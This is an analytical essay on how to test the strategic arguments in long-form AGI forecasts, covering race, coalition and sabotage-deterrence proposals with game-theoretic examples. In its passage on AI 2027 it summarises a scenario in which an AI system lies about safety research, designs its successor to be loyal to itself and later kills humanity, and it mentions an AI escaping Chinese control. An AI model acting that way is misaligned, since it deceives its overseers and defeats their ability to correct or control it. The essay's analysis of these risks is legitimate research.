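# Testing the strategic arguments in long-form AGI forecasts: assumptions, incentives and second-order effects

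## How to separate a strategic argument from a technical forecast

A long-form AGI forecast is a book-length or report-length account of how advanced artificial intelligence will, or should, develop. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. One of the best known forecasts is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released in June 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* came later. These documents combine predictions about the technology with claims about what governments and companies will, or should, do in response.

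The technical part of a forecast starts with compute, which means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, or the amount of calculation these perform. Forecasters extrapolate growth in compute, and in how efficiently programs use it, to estimate when AGI will arrive. Many then expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very rapid. The result would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A forecaster may then move to strategy and argue that the first state to develop superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and that the United States must therefore develop superintelligence before China.

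The forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 and the conclusion that the United States should therefore race need separate evidence. Test scores, trends in compute and measurements of how much research AI systems can do unaided bear on the forecast, but they have little bearing on whether to race. That depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI, what they would do if they saw an American sprint, whether American companies would cut corners, and whether a deal was available. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which came from work by RAND, an American research institute, to help the US Army plan, makes the same distinction between judging the security environment correctly and deciding correctly what to do about it. The distinction also shows in the AGI forecasts, where writers who expect broadly similar machines variously recommend winning the race, threatening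 rivals with sabotage and negotiating a verified slowdown.

### Granting the forecast

A reader can test the strategic claims separately by granting the technical ones. This means assuming that AGI arrives on the predicted date with the predicted abilities, then checking whether the recommendation follows.

The Chilcot Inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war shows why it is worth separating a strategic argument from a technical forecast. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), the inquiry found that the British government had stated the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty, that it had not exhausted the peaceful alternatives, and that its planning for the war was "wholly inadequate". If the weapons had existed, the intelligence would have been right, but the other two failings would have remained.

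Many objections to long-form AGI forecasts address only the technical forecast, not the strategy. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) criticizes four "leaps of faith" in *Situational Awareness*: that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, that a shortage of data will not hold them back, and that researchers will stop them from making things up. If AGI arrived in 2027 anyway, these objections would no longer matter, but the question of what the United States should do would still be unanswered.

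Such objections can also become outdated. Kannegieter cited 43 per cent as the best model score, as of July 2024, on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning on which humans averaged 84 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. Anyone who had rejected Aschenbrenner's strategy because of the 43 per cent score could no longer rely on it.

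An objection is strategic if it would still hold even if AGI arrived on schedule. Kannegieter raised one such objection when he warned that leaders who think a contest is existential, and only a few years from its end, "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it. He recalled the Latin American coups that the United States supported under the influence of domino theory. His claim is about how people behave when they hold a certain belief, so we can examine it without knowing what the machines will be able to do.

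Kannegieter is right that a ten-year delay would change the policy, since few people would nationalise laboratories unless they thought time had nearly run out. The effect of one premise can also depend on another. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI governance, gives the example of someone who would rather have AGI in twenty years than in five, but who might prefer the earlier date if it proves easy to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The group also reviews work by Hua and Belfield on European competition law, which separated technical variables (the main inputs to AI progress, its speed, the systems' capability) from non-technical ones (how many actors there are, whether they are firms or states, whether they compete). The possible values give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield examined most of the variables one at a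 time and missed effects like the one in the example. Sorting premises this way shows a reader where to look for evidence on each, though the premises may still depend on one another.

### The parts of a strategic argument

Analysing a strategic argument means answering five questions in a fixed order: who acts, what each actor believes and wants, what the proposal changes, how each actor responds, and what follows from the responses. One example is the proposal that the US government should fund a crash programme to reach AGI before China.

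"America" and "China" are too coarse as actors. The programme depends on decisions by the president, Congress, several competing companies, their investors, foreign chip makers, the Chinese leadership and Chinese companies, and these actors have different goals.

A reader who accepts a technical forecast should not assume that people in power believe it too. A Chinese leader who thinks AGI is thirty years away will not behave like one who expects it in 2030, even if the American forecasters are right. Premises about what actors believe, want or can do are strategic assumptions, and authors often base them on their own views. The *Red Team Handbook* from UFMCS, a US Army school, warns that people assume others share their views and beliefs, "even on the other side of the world". Military planners counter this with a red cell, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as a team that adopts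 the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary. A lone reader can do a rough version by retelling the proposal from the rival's side and asking what the rival would fear in it.

The next step is to identify what the proposal changes. It may give an actor new abilities or information. It may also include an incentive mechanism, which is meant to change behaviour by changing what an actor gains or loses from each choice. If an author expects companies or states to behave differently but the proposal doesn't change their abilities, information or incentives, the author is relying on goodwill and should say so.

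### How actors respond

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for describing the responses. A best reply is the choice that serves an actor best, given what the others do. For example, when the people in front of you at a concert stand up, your best reply is to stand. In an equilibrium, no actor would gain by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, let uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be what actor i gets from choosing sᵢ while the others choose s₋ᵢ. Then sᵢ* is a best reply if uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every sᵢ open to that actor, and a set of choices is an equilibrium if each choice is a best reply to the rest.

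An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. When a whole audience stands, nobody sees better than if everyone sat, and everyone's legs ache, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. There can also be more than one equilibrium, as with driving, where everyone keeping left is one and everyone keeping right is another. So an author who shows that a peaceful arrangement would be an equilibrium has shown that it could last once it existed, but not how the actors would get there from their current situation.

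These definitions give a quick way to check incentive mechanisms. Suppose parking costs £4 and the fine for not paying is £60. A driver who cares only about money will pay if the chance of a fine is above 4/60, or one in fifteen. Below that, doubling the patrols might persuade the driver to pay, but doubling the number of signs won't. The same arithmetic applies to defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, for one's own advantage. The reader compares what an actor would gain by defecting with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With AGI the gain might be enormous, so a penalty that deters motorists or polluters may be far too small.

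A threat or promise is credible if others have reason to believe that, when the moment comes, the actor will want to carry it out or will be unable to avoid it. Parents who threaten to turn the car round and cancel the holiday are not credible, because they would lose their own holiday too. A guest who has paid a non-refundable deposit is credible, because changing plans would now lose them money. When an author writes that a state "would" retaliate, or that a company "would" stop at a danger line, the reader should ask whether it would still want to, or have to, when faced with the consequences.

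A second-order effect is a consequence that arises because actors or systems respond to the first effect of an intervention. For example, a city widens a road and journeys get shorter, so commuters switch from the train to the car and the road fills up again. An effect is not second-order just because it comes late. If the new tarmac cracks after ten years, that is a delayed result of the building work. The first effect of the crash programme is more money and compute for American developers. It would have a second-order effect if Chinese leaders who had taken little interest in AGI concluded from it that they needed a programme of their own.

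### Two procedures for finding assumptions

Unstated premises are the hardest to test. RAND's method for finding them, assumption-based planning, starts with a finished plan and works backwards to the assumptions behind it. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about a characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. Their definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true, because what one person considers a fact, another often considers a guess.

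Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains its five steps through a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The planner first lists the assumptions: both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the weather holds, and the car starts. The planner then picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. The guest's availability is both on a first date, but for a spouse's birthday it is load-bearing and fairly safe.

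The other three steps deal with the assumptions that remain. Signposts are events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain on Friday morning. Shaping actions are meant to keep the assumption true, such as reserving the table or taking an unreliable car to the garage. Hedging actions prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour beforehand to lend a car. Hedging is harder to think about than shaping, because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

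We can test whether an argument depends on an assumption by negating the assumption and seeing what changes. Dewar and colleagues examined a draft US Army concept for future warfare, which assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. If that were false, the concept would still hold, since the Army could carry on in the same way alone. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would be in serious trouble if they weren't. Dewar and colleagues agreed with the concept's developers on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Among the examples printed in their report, only the implicit ones were arguably important by the negation test. This is a single case, but it suggests that checking only the assumptions an author lists can miss important ones.

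To find implicit assumptions, the same team advises looking for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful example, because a planner must believe something about the world to prefer attack to defence. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is less helpful, because every army wants good soldiers. The blog post *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026) recommends a cruder method, searching the text for "will" and "must". In a long-form forecast, this finds sentences like "China will steal the model" or "the government must step in", and each is worth adding to the list of assumptions.

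Plans also create assumptions that weren't part of the original problem. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The rebuilding stretches the company's finances, so it depends on interest rates staying stable for three years.

Applied to the crash programme, the method might start with the programme's assumption that Chinese agents cannot simply copy the finished model. This assumption is load-bearing, because a stolen model would wipe out the lead the money had bought, and it is plainly vulnerable. A confirmed theft from a leading laboratory would be a signpost. Tightening security would be a shaping action, and a hedging action would be to work out now what the United States would offer in negotiations if it had no lead. Dewar and colleagues add that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from deliberate deception,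 which is hard to ensure when rivals have every reason to hide their progress.

The method has been used on public arguments as well as on an organisation's own plans. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, applies it to rival counterterrorism policies, where strong emotions and deep uncertainty make the policies hard to compare.

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check, which suits predictions better than plans. It forms part of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a 2009 guide to analytic techniques, and has four steps:

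1. Write down the current line of analysis where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for that line to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the premises that the analysis cannot do without, and note what events or information would undermine them.

The IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a group version, taken from a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, in which outsiders join the discussion and the group rates each assumption as supported, uncertain or unsupported. Such exercises may or may not improve anyone's judgement, and Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing in the short term could "prove" a planning method.

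The wording of a question can introduce an unnoticed premise before either procedure begins. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's guide, gives a cautionary example: "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" An analyst who starts by assessing whether the government would collapse has already accepted that China will launch the rockets. "How can the United States win the race to AGI?" has the same flaw because it assumes that there is a race and that somebody can win it.

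### A worked example

The claim "if a democracy builds AGI first, the world will be safer" depends on a dozen premises, each of which belongs to one of three kinds. Technical premises concern what the systems can do, strategic premises concern what people and states will do, and value judgements concern what is worth having. Neither technical nor strategic evidence can settle the value judgements.

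| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives at a recognisable point, and one developer gets there before the others. | Technical |
| The leader's systems then improve so fast that rivals who rely on their own research stay behind for a period that matters. | Technical |
| Rivals do not close the gap by stealing or buying what they have not invented. | Strategic |
| AGI gives its holder the means to prevent or withstand dangerous uses of AI elsewhere. | Technical |
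| The developers can make the system do what they intend. | Technical |
| The hurry to be first does not lead them to skip the work that this takes. | Strategic |
| The elected government, rather than the company that built the system, decides how to use it. | Strategic |
| Courts, legislators and voters can still restrain a government that holds AGI. | Strategic |
| A government under such restraint uses AGI to reduce dangers to the world, and does so with more care than an autocracy would. | Strategic |
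| States that have fallen behind do not respond with sabotage or war. | Strategic |
| "Safer" means a lower risk of mass death or extinction, and subjection to a foreign power does not count against it. | Value judgement |
| If the risk falls for some people and rises for others, the total is what matters. | Value judgement |

A perfect technical forecast would settle four of the twelve premises. Some of the marks are debatable. Theft, for example, depends both on how well engineers can protect a model and on how hard a rival tries to steal it. A reader who finds a mixed premise like this should split it until each part has one mark.

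Negating each premise in turn shows that some matter more than others. If the developers cannot make the system do what they intend, it hardly matters whether they live in a democracy. If several states reach AGI within a few weeks of each other, being first matters very little. The premise about the elected government is less critical, because a responsible company might use the system just as well, although few people would want to rely on that. The premise about hurry becomes less likely to hold the more governments believe the sentence and act on it, because acting on it increases the hurry.

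The argument also depends on which alternative it uses for comparison. "Safer" usually means safer than if an autocracy had reached AGI first. If the alternative is instead a joint international project, or AGI arriving twenty years later, the premise about care needs quite different support.

Even if all twelve premises are true, the sentence does not establish whether a democracy should race. It compares two outcomes, but racing changes both how likely and how dangerous each one is. In an invented example, the world has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if a democracy is first and a 70 per cent chance if an autocracy is. Without a race, the democracy has a 60 per cent chance of being first, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. A race raises the democracy's chance of being first to 80 per cent, but haste lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe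 by ten percentage points whoever wins, so the overall chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76. The world is still twenty points safer if the democracy wins, but racing has made it more dangerous overall. On these figures, the race is worth running only if haste lowers safety by less than four points.

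## The case for winning the race and using the lead

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence before China does, then use their lead to make it safe and to decide who else may have it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in October 2024. Both men have to explain how the winner would use its lead before its rival catches up.

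### Aschenbrenner's argument

*Situational Awareness* makes the military argument in its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Aschenbrenner writes that once AI systems can do research, a country could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers and make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this could bring. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast.

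Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison applies to China only if an AGI lead could also overcome China's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is one of the more disputed steps in the argument. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

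Aschenbrenner expects China to be a formidable competitor once its leaders take AGI seriously. It can already make chips that he considers good enough, and in a decade it has added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal whatever else it needs from poorly guarded American companies. He also thinks a Chinese victory would be hard to reverse, because a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup or an uprising.

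Aschenbrenner (2024) also argues for a lead on safety grounds. He describes controlling AI systems much smarter than humans as an unsolved but "solvable" problem. Solving it might mean pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or moving a large share of compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but he writes that one with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety at all.

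He doesn't trust private companies to manage any of this. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might work with the companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without formally owning them. Researchers would accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and the state would guard the data centres.

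Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for government control. Only a state can keep out Chinese spies, competing companies would struggle to slow down together, and no chief executive should command the most powerful weapon in the world. Abroad, he wants a close alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In return for giving up their own superintelligence projects, other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence to attack them.

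Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. But he also calls it the only sane option and says that an early start would be better, so the chapter recommends the project as well as forecasting it. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the political changes he predicted had mostly not happened or had reversed, but this doesn't show whether they would have been wise.

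### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei set out an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz of Convergence Analysis, quotes the main passage. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to accept the same bargain than to compete.

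The offer is an incentive, but Amodei says the coalition's advantage might be "just a temporary one". If China expects to catch up in two years, it may do best to refuse the offer and wait. The bargain works only if the advantage lasts longer than China is willing to wait, or if the coalition can make it permanent.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by Eli Lifland and his co-authors, tells a story in which a leading American company, OpenBrain, discovers that its best AI system has probably been deceiving it. The system has lied about the results of safety research and is designing its successor to be loyal to itself. The evidence is not conclusive, and China is only months behind. OpenBrain and the government have to decide whether to slow down.

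In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development, the government deploys the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose reasoning people can read. It uses its lead to build a superintelligence that does what its overseers want, and the United States then makes a deal with China's AI, which has escaped Chinese control. OpenBrain is ahead in both endings when it chooses whether to slow down, so the story supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead is valuable only if the leader is willing to use it for safety work.

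*AI 2027* describes its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and Lifland and his co-authors say they do not endorse many of the actions in either ending. They found the slowdown ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, and they acknowledge that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and says that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The team recommends an international deal and a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. Citing the slowdown ending as a plan for winning the race therefore goes against the team's advice.

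### Which claims the argument depends on

Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of racing often treat as one, and discusses a fifth, that China would race anyway. *Situational Awareness* supports some of these claims much better than others.

| Claim | Support in *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|
| AI could, in principle, give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. | Argued, from the Gulf War and the speed of automated research. |
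| The United States could build such AI soon enough to justify the cost. | Argued, mainly from technical trends. |
| It would be good for the United States to have this advantage. | Half argued. There is much on the dangers of Chinese rule and little on what would restrain an American government. |
| China is racing, or would race whatever the United States did. | Mostly assumed. |
| Racing is better than the alternatives, even after rivals respond. | Argued briefly. One paragraph and a footnote dismiss a treaty. |

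The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead that would allow "complete world domination". The idea that whoever got to AGI first would have such a lead became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. World domination is a demanding standard. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Iraq is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument, since American technology destroyed its army in 1991 but American power could not control its politics after the 2003 invasion. Aschenbrenner could answer that the United States would not need to govern China, only to stop it from building a dangerous AI. That would be easier, but the Gulf War doesn't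 show that it is possible against a nuclear power.

Aschenbrenner predicts that China would race "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, which implies that the party had not done so when he wrote. Mateusz found no clear statement from the party that it wanted AI of this kind, and warns that an American crash programme intended to win a race with China could start one.

Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty because a country that broke it in secret might dominate everyone else before they could respond, which he calls "breakout". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a side that cheated and built a few hundred more would have gained very little. He thinks AI would be different because a lead of a few months could be decisive. The argument is serious, but it depends on that assumption about speed and on other countries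 not noticing the secret project in time.

### What the winner would do with its lead

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing to suppose that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China, and that China, alarmed, starts a crash programme of its own. He then asks, "Then what?" The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, seek international approval to bomb them, sell or give China the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. He wants supporters to say which they would choose, who would carry it out, and why a government would go through with it when there were easier options.

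Gwern's historical example is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Gwern considers this a workable way to preserve the monopoly, but says the United States was never going to do it. Asking the AGIs for a better idea isn't a plan either, he says, if they can only suggest things the government would refuse to do.

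Mateusz complains that supporters of racing rarely say what they would do with a lead, and names Amodei as an exception. Aschenbrenner should count as another. He would use part of the lead to work on alignment, use the new systems to build defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on its own AI in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the benefits. Amodei would use the lead to gain allies and isolate those who refused to join. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leader uses its lead to work on alignment first and negotiates afterwards.

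All three answers end with China accepting terms, and they contain much less about what happens if it refuses. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States would enforce the rules "if necessary", without explaining how it would do this to a nuclear power. Past American governments have been reluctant to use force to keep a rival from catching up. Mateusz notes that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s for this purpose. If Chinese leaders knew that American leaders would not use force this time either, the threat behind the deal would not be credible.

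Part of the disagreement is about how much can happen in a year. Gwern imagines a country with millions of useful AGIs and a rival close behind. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader's systems becoming so much more capable in that year that the rival never catches up. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar distinction. It argues that being first doesn't matter a great deal for most technologies, but would for AI if progress suddenly accelerated or if only one side knew how to align its systems.

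The lead also has to be long enough to serve several purposes. If, for example, safety work takes six months and military dominance requires a one-year lead, the United States would need to start eighteen months ahead. But in *AI 2027*, as Mateusz notes, China is only about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the American model. The safety work would use up the whole lead even without the theft.

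A leader with more compute may be able to devote resources to safety without stopping development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that the gap is growing. If the United States gave half its compute to alignment, it would still have five times as much as China for everything else. But American companies divide that compute among themselves, and each fears the others. This is one of the better arguments for a single project, or at least for an agreement among the companies.

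Even if the United States clearly won the race, it would have to know that China had stopped building AGI. *Contain and Verify*, an essay by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gives the example of a Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command only a small percentage of the time. Such a system would be dangerous even if the United States had a much more reliable one. The United States would therefore need ways to detect secret AGI projects anywhere, and according to the essay, researchers have hardly studied these. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because somebody might secretly break it, but the settlement he proposes could be broken in secret too. A dominant United States could reduce this risk by insisting on stricter inspections.

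### Whether the race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing from its own premises. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about their own survival. They derive three dangers from these premises.

The most immediate danger is war. If China could see that an American project was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories first, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, each with a problem. If China did not understand what was at stake, there would be no race to win. If the United States tried to keep the project secret,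 it would fail because the project would be too big to hide. If China believed that it could win, the race would be close and leave no time to spend on safety. A lead large enough to give the United States that time, as Aschenbrenner wants, would therefore also be the most likely to provoke an attack.

Aschenbrenner sees this danger and writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". His deal is meant to prevent one, but he would offer it when it was clear that the United States would win, which is also when China would have most reason to attack. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it with few consequences. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because China could still retaliate if the United States broke its word. But it would also look much more like the treaty that Aschenbrenner calls "fanciful".

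The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Assuming that someone does gain one therefore means assuming that sudden progress is more likely, which would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Losing control would also be far worse, since the AI is assumed to be able to defeat any army.

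The third is that whoever controlled the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions have restrained the government for centuries, and mentions generals who would refuse illegal orders. But in his scenario a Chinese dictator is secure because machines have replaced the people who might disobey, and the same machines would free an American president from that check. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need principles that override its operators' orders. Any national project would have to deal with this problem, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses the chain of command for such a project as well as its security.

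Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if the other raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs, where the American one comes first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
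| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so an American president who thought there was even a 15 per cent chance that China would hold back should hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with imperfect verification.

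The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If we change it to 9.5, holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. If it is more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that states need less confidence in each other as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. But that gap is nine points in both versions of the example, and the second requires six times as much confidence because racing alone and winning is worth more.

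They can justify a low value because they assume that states want only to survive. Such a state gains nothing from dominating others, so if it is sure its rival has stopped, even a small risk of disaster is a reason not to build superintelligence. Supporters of racing often want more than survival. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when democracy seemed to have won. Someone who valued this highly enough might prefer to race even if China had stopped.

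Another example in the same paper shows that survival alone can be a reason to race. In this example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its survival would go ahead. More generally, let r be the chance that a state's own project ends in disaster, and q the chance that its rival builds superintelligence if the state holds back. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state should hold back only when r is greater than q.

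So the two premises alone do not show that racing is self-defeating. They give reasons to think that r is higher than supporters of racing admit, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Tegmark does take one in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he calls the contest a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either reaches the finish. If he is right, r is close to 100 per cent and nobody should race. If r is 2 per cent and China is determined to build superintelligence, racing is the better choice under the same rule. Verification matters because it can change q. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would reverse the decision in the example, even though the technology would be no safer.

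### The best reply for the racers

Supporters of racing can point to the zero in the table. Holding back alone is the worst outcome for the United States, and it cannot choose restraint for China. They can add that a lead is useful even to people who want to slow down. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to negotiate or fix a safety problem, while a country that is level with its rival would fall behind. If talks fail, a country that has kept its lead is also better placed than one that has given it up.

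This reply makes a good case for protecting a lead, but a weaker one for sprinting to superintelligence. Better security at American companies would preserve the lead without speeding up the technology. Even that may carry a risk, as Katzke and Futerman point out, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing has more reason to attack. To justify a sprint, supporters would have to show that China would probably build superintelligence even if the United States offered to stop, and that the months gained would be worth the haste.

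## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Neither the United States nor China can choose restraint for the other, but each can try to wreck the other's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a deterrence policy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and they argue that fear of sabotage can deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which any attack would bring an equally devastating reply.

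The authors prefer MAIM to three other strategies. They argue that leaving AI developers alone would ignore the danger to national security, and that a moratorium would give each side a reason to cheat unless the other could check on it. They expect rivals to sabotage the third alternative, a national project to reach superintelligence first, as Aschenbrenner proposed. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his 2025 launch post for the paper, Hendrycks writes that the project's data centres would be easy to find and hit. He adds that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries and that many others would fail to get a security clearance.

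### Why a bid for dominance threatens every other state

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that states put their own security first because no higher authority will protect them. They then consider what happens to other states if a rival builds superintelligence, and what happens if the rival loses control of it.

A rival that kept control could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. The lesser form of advantage is "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, with weapons much like those Aschenbrenner imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such weapons from the position of a country that lacks them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025)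 add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

If the rival lost control, every country would be in danger, including the rival's allies. The authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, which could start an intelligence explosion with very little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a recursion the most plausible path to dominance, so the most likely way to win the race could also lead to disaster.

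The case for deterrence doesn't require states to agree on how hard AI is to control. Let c be the chance that the rival keeps control of its AI, D the harm to another state from being dominated, and L the harm to that state from an AI that nobody controls. The expected harm from a successful attempt to build superintelligence is cD + (1 − c)L. If D and L are both close to the loss of everything, the total is too, whatever c is. In that case, a Chinese leader who trusted American engineers to control their AI would have about as much reason to stop them as one who thought them reckless.

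Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for this kind of fear. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect some leaders to consider similar action against AI projects.

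### A description and a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default on the grounds that states already have both the motive and the means to sabotage AI projects. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" and say powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on getting ahead. On this view, a state that bids for dominance already risks sabotage, even if no government has announced a policy or signed a treaty.

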